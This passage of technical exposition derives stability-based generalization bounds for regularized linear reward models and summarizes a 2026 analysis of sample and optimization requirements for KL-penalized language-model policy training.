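This helps because the proof only compares models whose training sets differ by one sample, so it needs no cover of the function class. Suppose we train a model on n samples and measure its loss on a fresh one. Swapping the fresh sample with the i-th training sample does not change the distribution of the data, so the expected loss on the fresh sample equals the expected loss on sample i of a model trained with the fresh sample in its place. The two models' training sets differ by one sample, so their losses on sample i differ by at most β. Averaging over i shows that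 the model's expected loss on fresh data exceeds its average training loss by at most β in expectation.

For the linear reward model, adding a penalty λ|θ|² to the average squared loss makes ERM stable. The penalty gives the objective enough curvature that replacing one sample moves θ by at most 4/(λn), and hence changes any loss by at most β = 16/(λn). The penalty itself costs at most λ, because θ has length at most 1. With λ = 4/√n, the expected excess loss is at most

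λ + 16/(λn) = 8/√n.

This takes 6,400 samples for an excess of 0.1, whether there are 20 features or a million. The figure is an average over datasets, so it is not a guarantee with probability 0.95, but it agrees with the leading term of the Rademacher bound.

A stability argument also works for Nagarajan and Kolter's example. When one training input is left out, the score on that input falls from about 36y to about 4y, but the score still has the right sign in all but one case in 26,000. The swap argument then gives the correct, tiny gap.

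Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, apply the method to training language models with a KL penalty. The true reward of each response is available during training, so it is not learned from human preferences, despite the "RLHF" in the title. The learner must generalise from a sample of n prompts. They assume that the reward is linear in d known features, with limits on the lengths of the feature vectors and the true parameter vector. Each candidate policy is optimal, given the KL penalty, for some reward of this form.

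The main condition is feature coverage. As the number of prompts grows, the directions in which the features vary on those prompts must come to cover the feature space, so that the part of any feature vector outside them shrinks. Under this condition, the policy that is best on the sampled prompts falls short of the best policy by order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors.

The proof splits the shortfall into three parts. The first is the difference between the optimal objective on the sample and in expectation. The true parameter θ\* is optimal for each prompt, and therefore on every sample, so a concentration inequality for this one fixed policy bounds the difference. With features and θ\* of length at most 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this part is below 0.1 after about 60,000 prompts. The second part is the training algorithm's optimisation error. The third is the gap between the trained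 policy's objective on the sample and in expectation, which the proof bounds using stability.

The total is of order T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) after T steps of gradient ascent, and T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) if the gradients are stochastic. Ignoring constants, the first term falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps of gradient ascent, or after 100 million with stochastic gradients.

The required sample size depends on the number of features, d, again when Li and colleagues want the sample to determine θ\* exactly. If the features vary in every direction, with an average variance of at least σ, this happens once n exceeds a threshold that contains d times a logarithm, as the log covering number of a linear class does. For a vector of 20 features with length at most 1, σ is at most 1/20, so the threshold is at least 13.6 million prompts.

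The weaker coverage condition avoids this threshold by not requiring recovery of θ\* itself, but it can hide large constants. The bound on the optimisation error has the smallest positive variances of the features in its denominator, so the bound can be very large if the prompts barely cover some direction. Because the analysis takes the rewards as given, it cannot replace the earlier bounds on the number of comparisons needed to learn them.
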